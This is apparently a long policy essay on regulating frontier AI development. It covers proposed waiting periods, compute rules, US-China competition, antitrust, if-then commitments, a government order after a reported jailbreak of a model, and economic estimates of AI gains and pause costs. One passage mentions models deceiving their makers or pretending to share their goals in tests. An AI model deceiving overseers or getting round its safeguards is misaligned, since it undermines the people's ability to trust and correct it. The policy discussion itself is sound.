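Much would depend on how "significantly greater" was interpreted, because a lab could try to avoid the wait by training a series of slightly better models, none of which counted as a significant advance on the one before. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that had completed a wait.

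Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks the whole approach is much too weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) takes the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying on itself and assumes six more generations of Claude before the company loses the ability to stop its AI. Six such waits add up to 84 days, which he considers a trivial gain if the race ends in disaster. Amodei's 60 to 90 days would give about 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two that Amodei wants. But Häggström generously assumes that all progress stops during each wait, and the true gain would be smaller because older models would keep working. Amodei's proposal probably falls short of his own target unless the regulator uses its power to lengthen the wait.

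His fifth principle, which he calls pacing the frontier, would set capability thresholds. A model that reached one would have to meet a matching standard of safety and security, and the authorities could stop its training or deployment if it did not. Altman and Brockman, who lead a rival company, ask for much the same thing. Neither company has published the thresholds or standards it would want in a law, and choosing them is most of the difficulty.

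Amodei also wants federal law to serve mostly as a minimum standard, so that states could go further in most areas. Obeying it would not protect a company from lawsuits, and companies that failed to take reasonable care would still pay for the harm. He does not think liability is enough on its own.

Progressive Democrats want much more. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Sanders to outlaw superintelligent AI: "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control." Amodei opposes a halt because he does not want authoritarian states to build such systems first, expects great benefits from AI, and believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

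### What the labs have done without a law

Anthropic has postponed pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights (its parameters) from theft and to improve the model's alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). No security incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic says it will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. Smaller research projects have continued, so the company will recover some of the lost time.

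Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff from building more capable models to safety and security, with over 100 more to follow. It has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It now trains its most sensitive models on restricted computers, and it has paused general releases of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. Parekh notes that Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

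These sacrifices are real, and they count against the claim that no lab can slow alone. Anthropic's shares even rose by about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the delay. But one morning's trading is poor evidence, and six weeks is not long. Anthropic's wait of 14 days is a quarter or less of what Amodei asks of the whole industry, which suggests how far he thinks one company can go by itself. Häggström replies that a company that believes it may be helping to destroy the world should stop, regardless of what its rivals do. Others answer that the remaining labs would carry on, and people who agree about the danger now argue heatedly over this.

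Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, but a company could keep every promise in it and still train its next model as fast as it liked. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) lists the accord's subjects as internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Amodei says that it encourages steps similar to embedded evaluators. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. It might still help a later law, since an auditor who already knew a lab's systems could check compliance with a waiting period sooner than a new one could.

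### Limiting computing power or limiting risk

In August, before either of Amodei's pacing essays, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed ways to slow American labs. They include compute allocation requirements, rules about how a lab divides its computing power among different kinds of work. For example, a lab with 100,000 chips might have to use no more than 20,000 of them on making models more capable, and could use the rest to serve customers and study safety. Such a rule would slow the frontier without reducing the use of existing models. It might also make those models cheaper, because the lab would have spare chips to run them on.

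An inspector can count a lab's chips more easily than judge how dangerous its models are. The hard part would be separating safety research from other work, since research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful. A lab would have an incentive to describe such a project as safety research.

The Project also considers a rule that limits the risk a lab creates and lets the lab decide how to reduce it. Companies would have a reason to agree on safer algorithms even if they were ten times less efficient. They could also move ahead when they had strong evidence that it was safe, which would give researchers more time with capable models that could help with safety work. The Project thinks a well-run version of this rule would be ideal. But estimates of risk are subjective, so an incompetent or malicious government could do more damage with this rule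 than with one based on counting chips.

Amodei's plan also depends heavily on officials' judgement, especially in deciding whether to block a model. After the June order, this is a serious reason to prefer rules that an outsider can check, such as a limit on chips and a waiting period, even if they are cruder. Congress could pass these first and add the power to block models once an agency has the staff to use it well.

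### Foreign labs will not stop

Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) quotes Sacks's warning that regulation would "handicap the U.S. relative to China, which will not adopt the same constraints". Amodei also fears that authoritarian states could build powerful AI first, but he disagrees with Sacks about how much of its lead the United States can safely give up and whether it can extend that lead.

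The waiting period would shorten the American lead over China by less than it seems. If American labs each trained two significantly better models a year and lost 15 to 45 days on each, as in the examples above, they would lose one to three months a year. If nothing else changed, losing three months a year would erase a six-month lead, the low end of Amodei's estimate, in two years. The United States could stay ahead for a while under a modest rule, but a much longer wait would soon use up its lead.

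Amodei wants to lengthen the lead by restricting chips. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, he supports three bills to tighten export controls, including one that would require closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad. Lawmakers are trying to add them to the defence bill that must pass this year. His reply to Sacks therefore depends partly on a vote in the next few weeks, and on whether smugglers and Chinese chipmakers can undo the effects of the controls.

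American executives weakened the objection themselves when they warned officials in Washington that Chinese firms were closing the gap by "distilling" American models, which means training their own models on the answers of stronger ones. If they are right, some Chinese progress depends on American progress, and Chinese firms would have less to copy if American labs slowed down. Nobody outside the Chinese firms knows how much of their progress comes this way. The effect would be stronger if labs delayed releases, which Amodei's waiting period would not require.

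The best answer to Sacks would be an agreement with China. The two governments have agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents, which is useful but limits nobody's research. IFP recommends that the United States use its talks with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid gains in capability and to prepare ways of verifying them. The AI Futures Project wants to move from an American limit to an international one as early as possible, but thinks the American limit is worth having even with the threat from China. Sacks may be right that Beijing would refuse, but no American government has yet offered China a limit that it had first accepted for its own labs, so he has no more evidence for his prediction than his opponents have for theirs.

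### The proposers would gain from the rules

Critics also accuse Anthropic of wanting rules its competitors cannot afford, a version of Sacks's capture argument. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, compares Amodei's plan to a drug company designing an approval process so costly that no one can sell generic copies. It singles out the power to block models as a restriction on open-source AI.

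The waiting period is a poor tool for this purpose because it would delay the company with the best new model and give a firm further behind time to catch up. The law also would not give Anthropic the protection from lawsuits that Sacks suspects the labs want, because Amodei says compliance should not excuse a company from liability.

The charge that such rules protect established labs from competition is stronger against capability thresholds. A standard for very capable models might require developers to protect the weights from theft, as Anthropic is now trying to do with its own. No open-weight model could meet that standard, since its maker gives the weights to everyone. The law would in effect ban open-weight models above the threshold, and companies such as Anthropic that sell access to closed models would lose some of their cheapest competitors. A ban might be right if the models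 were dangerous enough, but Congress should decide that openly, after a debate about open-weight models, because a security standard written by technicians could have the same effect without a vote.

### Joint restraint is a cartel

Labs that agree to slow down together may violate antitrust law even if their motive is good. In June, after Anthropic had raised the possibility of a coordinated pause that outsiders could verify, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the law might prevent it.

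The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, and argued that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that competitors cannot justify such a restriction by claiming that competition is dangerous. Labs could argue that a pause in research differs from a ban on price competition, and they might win. But people who successfully sue a cartel can collect three times their losses, so a company's lawyers would be reluctant to test that argument in court.

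Even sharing information carries some risk. OpenAI has published figures on its perplexity progress, though they are valuable to competitors, because it hopes other labs will adopt the same measure. Publishing the figures is safer than passing them privately to rivals, which antitrust enforcers would view with more suspicion.

Amodei acknowledged in September that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. A statute avoids most of this difficulty. If Congress orders every lab to wait 60 days, the labs are obeying the law and have no agreement among themselves to defend. They can also lobby for that law together, because the Supreme Court has protected joint appeals to government since 1961. The legal objection is therefore strongest against a private agreement like the one Sacks suggested.

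A legal limit could still have some of the effects of a cartel. If every lab has to wait, each can spend less on racing the others, and customers may wait longer for better models and pay more in the meantime. Customers would lose as much under a statute as under a private deal, but elected legislators would have decided that the added safety justified the loss, and voters could remove them for a bad decision.

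## The case for building the power to regulate before using it

Anthropic and OpenAI want capability thresholds written into law, but the US government is struggling to hire people who could set them well. In their April 2026 essay *Radical Optionality*, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, advise governments to avoid heavy rules for now and build up the information, staff and legal authority they would need to act later.

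### Four assumptions, once five

The argument starts from four assumptions. Transformative AI may well arrive within ten years. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what good or harm it will bring, or how best to govern it. Because it will have major military uses, it will eventually need some government oversight. The institutions to provide that oversight take years to build.

A preview version of the essay had a fifth assumption, that the benefits of transformative AI would probably outweigh its risks. The published version drops it, which makes the argument easier for a pessimist to accept. Winter and Bullock now write that no one can establish the assumption scientifically, though they still rely on a rough rule that new technologies have usually helped in the long run.

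Winter and Bullock do not defend the first assumption, which Narayanan and Kapoor would probably reject because they forecast slow change. To support the third, Winter and Bullock argue that even someone who thinks governments overregulated nuclear power would not let private citizens buy nuclear bombs. The comparison is loose, since bombs have no everyday use and most uses of a frontier model are harmless. The June order against Fable 5 is better evidence for the assumption, since it came from an administration that had promised to free AI companies from regulation.

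The plan is "radical" because Winter and Bullock would spend an almost unlimited amount on it. They reason that even a 95% chance of wasting the money is acceptable if there is a 5% chance of improving the outcome of the most important invention in history. Taken literally, that would justify nearly any programme with a small chance of helping, and it assumes that the programme cannot make things worse. Their more useful claim is that certain measures would make people safer while costing AI companies almost nothing, but that has to be checked for each measure.

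### What a government could do that it cannot do now

Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed that developers of the most advanced systems report their safety test results and how they protected their models' weights. It dropped the proposal after Trump revoked the executive order behind it. California and New York require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but Winter and Bullock think states are poorly equipped to handle the most sensitive details. With a federal reporting law, officials could find out before a model went on sale that the lab's own tests had revealed a dangerous ability. They now depend on the lab choosing to tell them.

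Protecting whistleblowers would help the government learn what companies leave out of their reports. California already protects employees who report that their employer has broken a law. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, also protects people who disclose catastrophic risks, but only if managing those risks is part of their job. Suppose an engineer who works on making models faster discovers that an unreleased model can hack into banks. Building such a model may be legal, so she may have no protection if she tells the government. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill from Senator Chuck Grassley, would protect her if the danger was "substantial and specific".

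Flexible definitions would let a regulator change which models a law covers without waiting for a new statute. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. That figure leaves out the company's other research, so the comparison is rough, but a cost limit fixed in law would have become outdated. Winter and Bullock concede that legislators probably added the limit to reassure start-ups. If an agency can change the definition, small firms have less assurance that the law will keep exempting them.

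The government also needs its own testers so that it can check a lab's claims without relying on the lab or its competitors. Winter and Bullock would write the Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law, expand its role and increase its funding. Its British counterpart gets roughly ten times as much. Because the government cannot match the labs' salaries, they also suggest a reserve corps of private experts it could call on in an emergency.

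Finally, the government could publish detailed security standards for model weights and make compliance a condition of federal contracts, as the Pentagon already does with cybersecurity. Security matters because delaying the release of a dangerous model does not keep it from a foreign government that has already stolen the weights. A lab that did not want federal contracts could ignore the standards, however.

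Keeping options open also means leaving state laws alone until a federal law replaces them. Congress enacted only 27 laws in 2023, so a federal ban on state AI laws would be hard to undo. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban from a budget bill. The idea returned this autumn in a draft bill that Anthropic gave privately to lawmakers. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that the draft would have overridden state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. That is in tension with Amodei's public support for letting states go further than federal law in most areas. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of the draft.

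### If-then commitments and what became of them

Winter and Bullock also recommend if-then commitments, an idea that AI companies tried first. Holden Karnofsky set it out in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer or government states in advance that if a model has a certain capability, certain protections must be in place. For example, if a model can guide an untrained person through making a nerve agent, its developer may not release it (or, in a stricter version, train a stronger one) until the developer shows that users cannot get around the safeguards and that thieves cannot copy the weights.

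People can support a rule that takes effect only when a model reaches a capability threshold without agreeing on when that will happen. Someone who expects it to take thirty years can accept the rule because they expect it to restrict no one until then, while someone who expects it next spring gets a restriction that takes effect then. They still have to agree on how to test for the capability and what counts as adequate protection, but they can do that more calmly before a valuable product depends on the answer.

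Anthropic adopted the best-known commitment of this kind in September 2023, in its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. Firstpost reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. The new policy relies on a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic had revised it four more times by July.

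Karnofsky supported the change. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he now considers the strategy of making specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. Mowshowitz treats the change as a question of trust, because Anthropic had promised not to go ahead when it would be dangerous.

The episode supports one of Winter and Bullock's replies to people who would leave AI governance to private bodies. An industry group may write better standards than a government could, but it cannot force a member to obey them. Anthropic could cancel its own commitment as soon as competition made it burdensome. Yet the company still delayed its next training run in November after dropping the pledge, so a company may slow down without one if its leaders want to. The old policy also had an effect beyond Anthropic. GovAI notes that frameworks of this kind became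 a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

A LessWrong post, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, suggests that people writing such commitments in 2020 would have called for a pause if AI seemed to deceive its makers or pretended to share their goals. Models have since done these things or come close, and companies have kept going. The post concludes that the companies should pause now. But the trigger may have been a poor one, because a model that deceives researchers in a contrived test is much less dangerous than the systems people had in mind in 2020. Either way, the commitment would not have worked as intended.

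### The June order as a test

In June the US government had no law that let it block a dangerous model, so it used export controls. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export and takes effect without public consultation. The department had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls this one unprecedented in breadth because it covered every foreign national.

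The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, looked legally weak. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in listed countries such as Russia and China. The letter did not explain what military-intelligence use Fable 5 had, or why the restriction should cover Canadians.

It was also unclear whether using Fable 5 counts as an export at all. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But Fable 5's users receive answers, not its weights or source code, and the department had classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could reply that access lets a rival distil the model, as Anthropic itself has warned. The Harvard essay finds this unconvincing because the rules exempt compiled software,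 the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government and calls the legal framework at least plausible on its face. If a model's answers helped someone build a cyberweapon, those answers might count as controlled technology. But he notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which it would hardly have needed to do if the controls already covered it. The administration had also cancelled a Biden-era rule that put model weights on the control list, which left it with a private letter instead of a public rule.

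The department later let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, then withdrew the order. Legion, a Californian legal software company with developers in Canada, had sued on 23 June and called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. Legion dropped the case after the withdrawal, so its suit never produced a ruling on whether the order was legal. The next company to receive such a letter will know little more about its rights than Anthropic did.

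The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, whom Ramzanali and Lenhart cite, call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. It was also hard to tell whether a grudge had motivated the order. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department had blacklisted Anthropic in February, publicly celebrated it, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. Anthropic says government testers had helped probe the model's safeguards before launch, and that officials later gave it only verbal evidence of the flaw.

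Winter and Bullock's measures would have helped with part of this. A well-funded testing agency could have judged for itself whether the jailbreak was serious, leaving both sides less room to dispute the facts. But reporting, testing and hiring do not give anyone the legal power to block a model. Congress would have had to grant that power by passing an if-then rule or something like it. Such a rule might have required Anthropic to stop the reported technique within a week or withdraw Fable 5. Anthropic eventually stopped the technique with a filter, so most customers might never have lost access.

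### Small firms, late triggers and bad governments

Critics of reporting rules say that even light paperwork burdens small firms. Winter and Bullock answer that the Biden-era proposal would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. That estimate leaves out the work of preparing the email, but frontier labs already run most of the tests involved. Their answer holds as long as the law covers only such labs. European officials admit that deciding when a firm that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for a new one is "a difficult question with potentially large economic implications."

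The objection that the warning may come too late is harder to answer. Winter and Bullock accept that a model may have abilities its own makers do not know about, and an option to regulate is of little use without time to act on it. They argue that better information makes late discovery less likely and reduces the need for a panicked response. But an email every few months is slow compared with the developments Amodei fears inside the labs. Without the waiting period he proposes, a lab could finish a model in January and have it working on the next one before the government read about it in March. To give warning in time, reports would have to arrive before a lab used a new model internally.

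A government might also abuse its new powers. Bullock (2026) admits that he cannot promise it won't, but expects companies to prefer a competent regulator if public demand for regulation suddenly rises. Winter and Bullock leave broader emergency powers out of their plan, partly because of how the Pentagon treated Anthropic. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. A federal judge in California called the designation "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026) in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. In September a divided appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Courts can restrain officials who use their powers vindictively,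 but cases take months and courts may disagree with each other.

Winter and Bullock's main safeguard is oversight by Congress and the White House, but White House oversight is no help when the White House is the source of the abuse. A reader of Bullock's article pointed out that on 29 June the Supreme Court ended the independence of the Federal Trade Commission, whose members the president can now fire at will. A new AI agency could be in the same position. Winter and Bullock also propose that officials use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders, and they argue that being good at safety tests does little to help a government oppress people. That argument is mostly right, though a president could use a disputed test result as an excuse to punish a company. Publishing the tests and the pass mark in advance would make this harder.

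The opposite danger is that the government builds these powers and never uses them. If AI progress stalls, this wastes some public money, a cost Winter and Bullock accept. It would be much worse if the evidence were clear and officials still did nothing because the industry was too rich or too popular to restrain. Winter and Bullock have no real reply to this. An if-then rule with the force of law would help more than a power that officials may use when they see fit, because once a model passed the threshold, anyone who wanted to let the company carry on would have to defend that decision in public.

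## How large the gains are and how much of them needs many developers

AI already speeds up some kinds of work a great deal, but few firms can see the effect in their results yet. The best evidence comes from software development, because programmers started using AI early and their tools record almost everything they do.

### What AI has added so far

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. He would measure their output by the number of pull requests, the batches of code changes that programmers submit for colleagues to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average developer submitted 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026, so the company reached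 its target in the tenth month.

Other things changed at the company over those months, so AI did not cause the whole increase. To isolate its effect, the researchers compared each developer's output with the same person's output before using AI, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. They estimated that AI raised output by about 46%. The gain was about 12% when developers first started using the tools and grew as they kept using them. Two other methods, which compare developers only with colleagues who had not yet started, gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use, but they admit they cannot measure its size precisely, because developers chose when to start and how much to use AI.

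With the extra code, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI tools reviewed rose to 84%. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, though some defects take longer to show. The gain was 44% in code repositories started since 2022 and only 12%, too small to distinguish from chance, in older ones. Few companies could expect a larger gain, since this one was keen on AI and did not limit what its engineers spent on it.

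*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that AI tools increased the code developers wrote much more than the software they released. It studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each developer who took up an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. Developers with the full range of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, recorded 180% more code changes and worked on 50% more projects, but released only 30% more software. New apps also appeared faster in the main app stores, but total use of new apps did not rise. Either many of the new apps are poor or customers need time to find them. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, so it may miss some of the benefit.

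Outside software, the gains are harder to find. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade the annual reports of America's largest listed companies. It found that 11% of them had built AI deeply into their business in 2025, and two-thirds of that group were technology firms. Companies that used AI heavily had higher profit margins but no more revenue per employee. Higher profits may have made it easier for these companies to invest in AI.

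Smaller firms use AI less than larger ones. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's compilation of US Census Bureau surveys, puts the share of American employers using AI at 17.3% in mid-November 2025 and 24.6% in early October 2026. Use grew faster than firms expected. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 20% and 23% of businesses surveyed from December to May thought they would be using AI six months later. Comparisons with earlier or later years need care because the Bureau widened its question in November 2025 and then, under a presidential order, replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in October 2026 (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*).

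*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 57% of the firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Only 2% had cut jobs because of it.

The gains from AI may already be coming with fewer jobs for some young workers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering millions of Americans. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the least exposed. Their employment in the most exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the least exposed (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no such gap, and the gap among young workers comes mostly from reduced hiring rather than more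 dismissals.

The researchers do not claim that AI caused this. The gap shrinks once they account for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI spread. Results from other countries are mixed. In France, permanent hires of people in their twenties have fallen 28.3% in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% in the least, according to Bertheau's *L’IA ne licencie pas (encore) les jeunes mais elle ne les embauche plus* (2026). Statistics Canada found no broad effect on hiring up to August 2026, according to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. In the United States, Fairlie and Wu's *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026) found no jump in graduates' unemployment this summer. This does not contradict the payroll records, because a young person who gives up looking for an office job and takes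 other work would not count as unemployed.

### Why forecasts run from 1% in a decade to 30% a year

*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, contains the best-known low forecast. Acemoglu estimated that AI could affect about 20% of the economy's tasks and that firms would find it worth using for 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. He put the average cost saving on these tasks at about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a rise of 0.66% in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. With some extra investment, output would be about 1% higher after ten years.

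Acemoglu based his estimates of the savings per task on experiments with early chatbots and coding assistants, and newer evidence suggests the savings are larger. In the study by Demirer and colleagues, autocomplete alone increased software releases by 10%, and adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total to 30%. But by Acemoglu's formula, even if AI could profitably do twice as many tasks and save twice as much on each, output from the same resources would rise by only 2.6% over the decade. The formula leaves out new products and faster scientific research, where optimists expect most of the gain.

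In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examined what would happen if AI could replace workers in almost every task. An economy can build computers faster than it can raise new workers. The extra output from those computers would pay for more computers, which would produce still more output and do the research that improves the next ones. Growth could then pass 30% a year, a rate that doubles an economy in less than three years and that no large economy has ever sustained. They called this plausible but did not think the evidence justified high confidence.

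These forecasts differ mainly because their authors disagree about how much work will still need people. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows, which means that neither can do much without the other. Suppose that output depends equally on AI's work, A, and on people's checking and finishing, H, and that both start at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is

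(½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI does twice as much and people do the same as before, output rises by 21%. If AI does ten times as much, output rises by 26%, and further increases in AI's work add almost nothing. These figures give AI's work and people's work equal weight, which is only for illustration. Output could not double unless people also did nearly 60% more checking and finishing. The low forecasts assume people will still do this work, while explosive growth requires AI to do the checking as well, along with nearly everything else.

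This might change as it did at the software company, where AI took over part of the reviewers' work within a year and developers did not undo a larger share of the changes afterwards. AI seems less likely to take over building inspections or clinical trials as quickly, because much of the delay there has nothing to do with thinking speed.

Most economists expect something between these extremes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists expected AI to improve greatly by 2030 but growth and productivity to stay close to their historical trends. They gave a 14% chance to a rapid scenario in which AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Even in that scenario, according to Wladawsky-Berger's (2026) blog summary of the survey, they expected American growth of only 3.3% a year in 2030 and 3.5% in 2050, up from 2.4% in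 2025. They also expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from about 63% to 55% by 2050.

Better forecasts of AI progress would therefore do little to reduce the economists' disagreement. According to the survey's breakdown, quoted on the blog Bayesian Investor, differences about how fast AI will improve account for 0.3% of the variation in their forecasts of growth in 2030, while differences about how the economy would respond to any given level of AI account for 16.1%. The blog's writer disagrees with the typical forecaster mostly about how fast AI will spread, and expects its effects on the whole economy to become obvious around early 2030.

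The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed expect AI to raise their firms' output by 0.8% over the next three years, nearly as much as Acemoglu forecast over ten years. They may be too hopeful, since they report almost no effect so far.

### The cost of a year without better models

Suppose every lab stopped improving its best models for one year, while firms and households kept adopting existing ones. The gain from AI in any later year depends on the best models' potential value, meaning what they would be worth if everyone used them fully, and on the share of that value people realize. The pause would delay growth in potential value by a year but, on this assumption, wouldn't change the share realized. If potential value would otherwise grow at a rate g each year, the gain in every later year would be smaller by a fraction 1 − 1/(1 + g).

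In the slow case, AI adds about 1% to output after ten years, as Acemoglu forecasts, and the value of the best models grows by 5% a year. That 5% is a guess for a world where people remain the bottleneck and better models add little. The fast case uses the economists' rapid scenario, in which growth is about one percentage point higher than otherwise, so output is about 10% higher after ten years. The value of the best models grows by 30% a year in this case, about as fast as the effect on software releases grew in the Demirer study, where it tripled over roughly four years.

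| | Slow case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|
| AI's addition to yearly output after ten years, with no pause | 1% | 10% |
| Yearly growth in the value of the best models | 5% | 30% |
| Share of the gain lost to a one-year pause | 5% | 23% |
| AI's addition after ten years, with the pause | 0.95% | 7.7% |
| Loss in the tenth year, for an economy of $30 trillion | $14 billion | $690 billion |

The pause would preserve 95% of the gain in the slow case and 77% in the fast one. The lost $690 billion is more than 2% of the economy in that year. If AI improved fast enough to double the value of the best models every year, the pause would cost half the gain. So people who expect the most from AI should also expect a pause to cost the most.

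The calculation probably overstates the loss by assuming that labs never catch up, since they could spend the year on research and then move faster once the pause ended. It may also understate the loss, because better models attract new users and lead existing ones to do more. Demirer and colleagues found that the effects on developers rose around the launches of major models, but they could not separate the effect of new models from that of practice. When they tested for a jump in August 2025, a month with no launch, they found one as large as those after the real launches. Developers in the study produced about 1.5 times as much after three months of using the tools and twice as much after nine. If practice explains most of that, many firms would have plenty left to gain from today's models during a pause.

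A permanent rule would reduce the gains from AI more than a single pause of the same strictness, because its delays add up. Judging by the examples in the discussion of Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait, that wait might delay American labs by one to three months a year. After ten years the best models would be 10 to 30 months behind where they would otherwise be. That would reduce the tenth year's gain by 4% to 11% in the slow case and by 20% to 48% in the fast one. Supporters of such a rule have good reason to review it every few years.

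### What extra developers add

More developers could increase the gains from AI by competing on price, serving customers the largest labs neglect, and giving deployers more to experiment with.

AI prices have fallen fast. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* tracked the cheapest model that could match GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on a standard test of knowledge. The price of a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) fell from $20 in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. Some of this drop would have happened with a single seller, because chips and software improved. But a monopolist could have kept much of the saving as profit, whereas a firm with several rivals usually has to pass it on to customers.

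Strong price competition does not require dozens of developers. In a 1991 study of dentists, plumbers and other local trades in small American towns, Timothy Bresnahan and Peter Reiss found that competition grew much stronger when a second or third firm arrived and changed little after the fifth. Frontier AI differs from these trades because its fixed costs are enormous and customers can buy from anywhere, but the finding still suggests that going from two labs to five lowers prices much more than going from five to twenty.

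Open-weight models add a different kind of pressure, because any company with enough chips can run the same model and sell access to it. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue studied an online marketplace where software developers choose among many models. Closed models cost about six times as much as open ones on average, yet customers used them for 80% of their tokens. Nagle and Yue estimated that switching to open models wherever they were both cheaper and better would have saved customers about $25 billion in 2025. That suggests the potential gains from open models are large but mostly unrealized, perhaps because customers trust a familiar supplier or do not want to rebuild their systems. The figures are a year old, and customers on such a marketplace are more willing to shop around than most.

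Price matters more as people hand longer jobs to AI. At the company in the He study, spending on one AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. A business paying that for hundreds of engineers has a strong reason to look for a cheaper model. Most small firms don't, because they spend little on AI. In a Goldman Sachs survey of graduates of its small-business programme, 73% of those using AI paid nothing or less than $100 a month, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses*.

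The same survey gives a rough idea of how many small firms want a specialised model. Of the owners who use AI, 86% use general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, 54% use AI features in their existing software, and 12% use something custom-built. These owners had taken a business course, so they are probably more ambitious than most. The figures do not prove that large labs serve everyone well, because a firm cannot buy a tool that nobody has made. For example, nursing homes use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient care, according to Kent Applied. Nursing homes may have less use for AI, or developers may have given them less attention.

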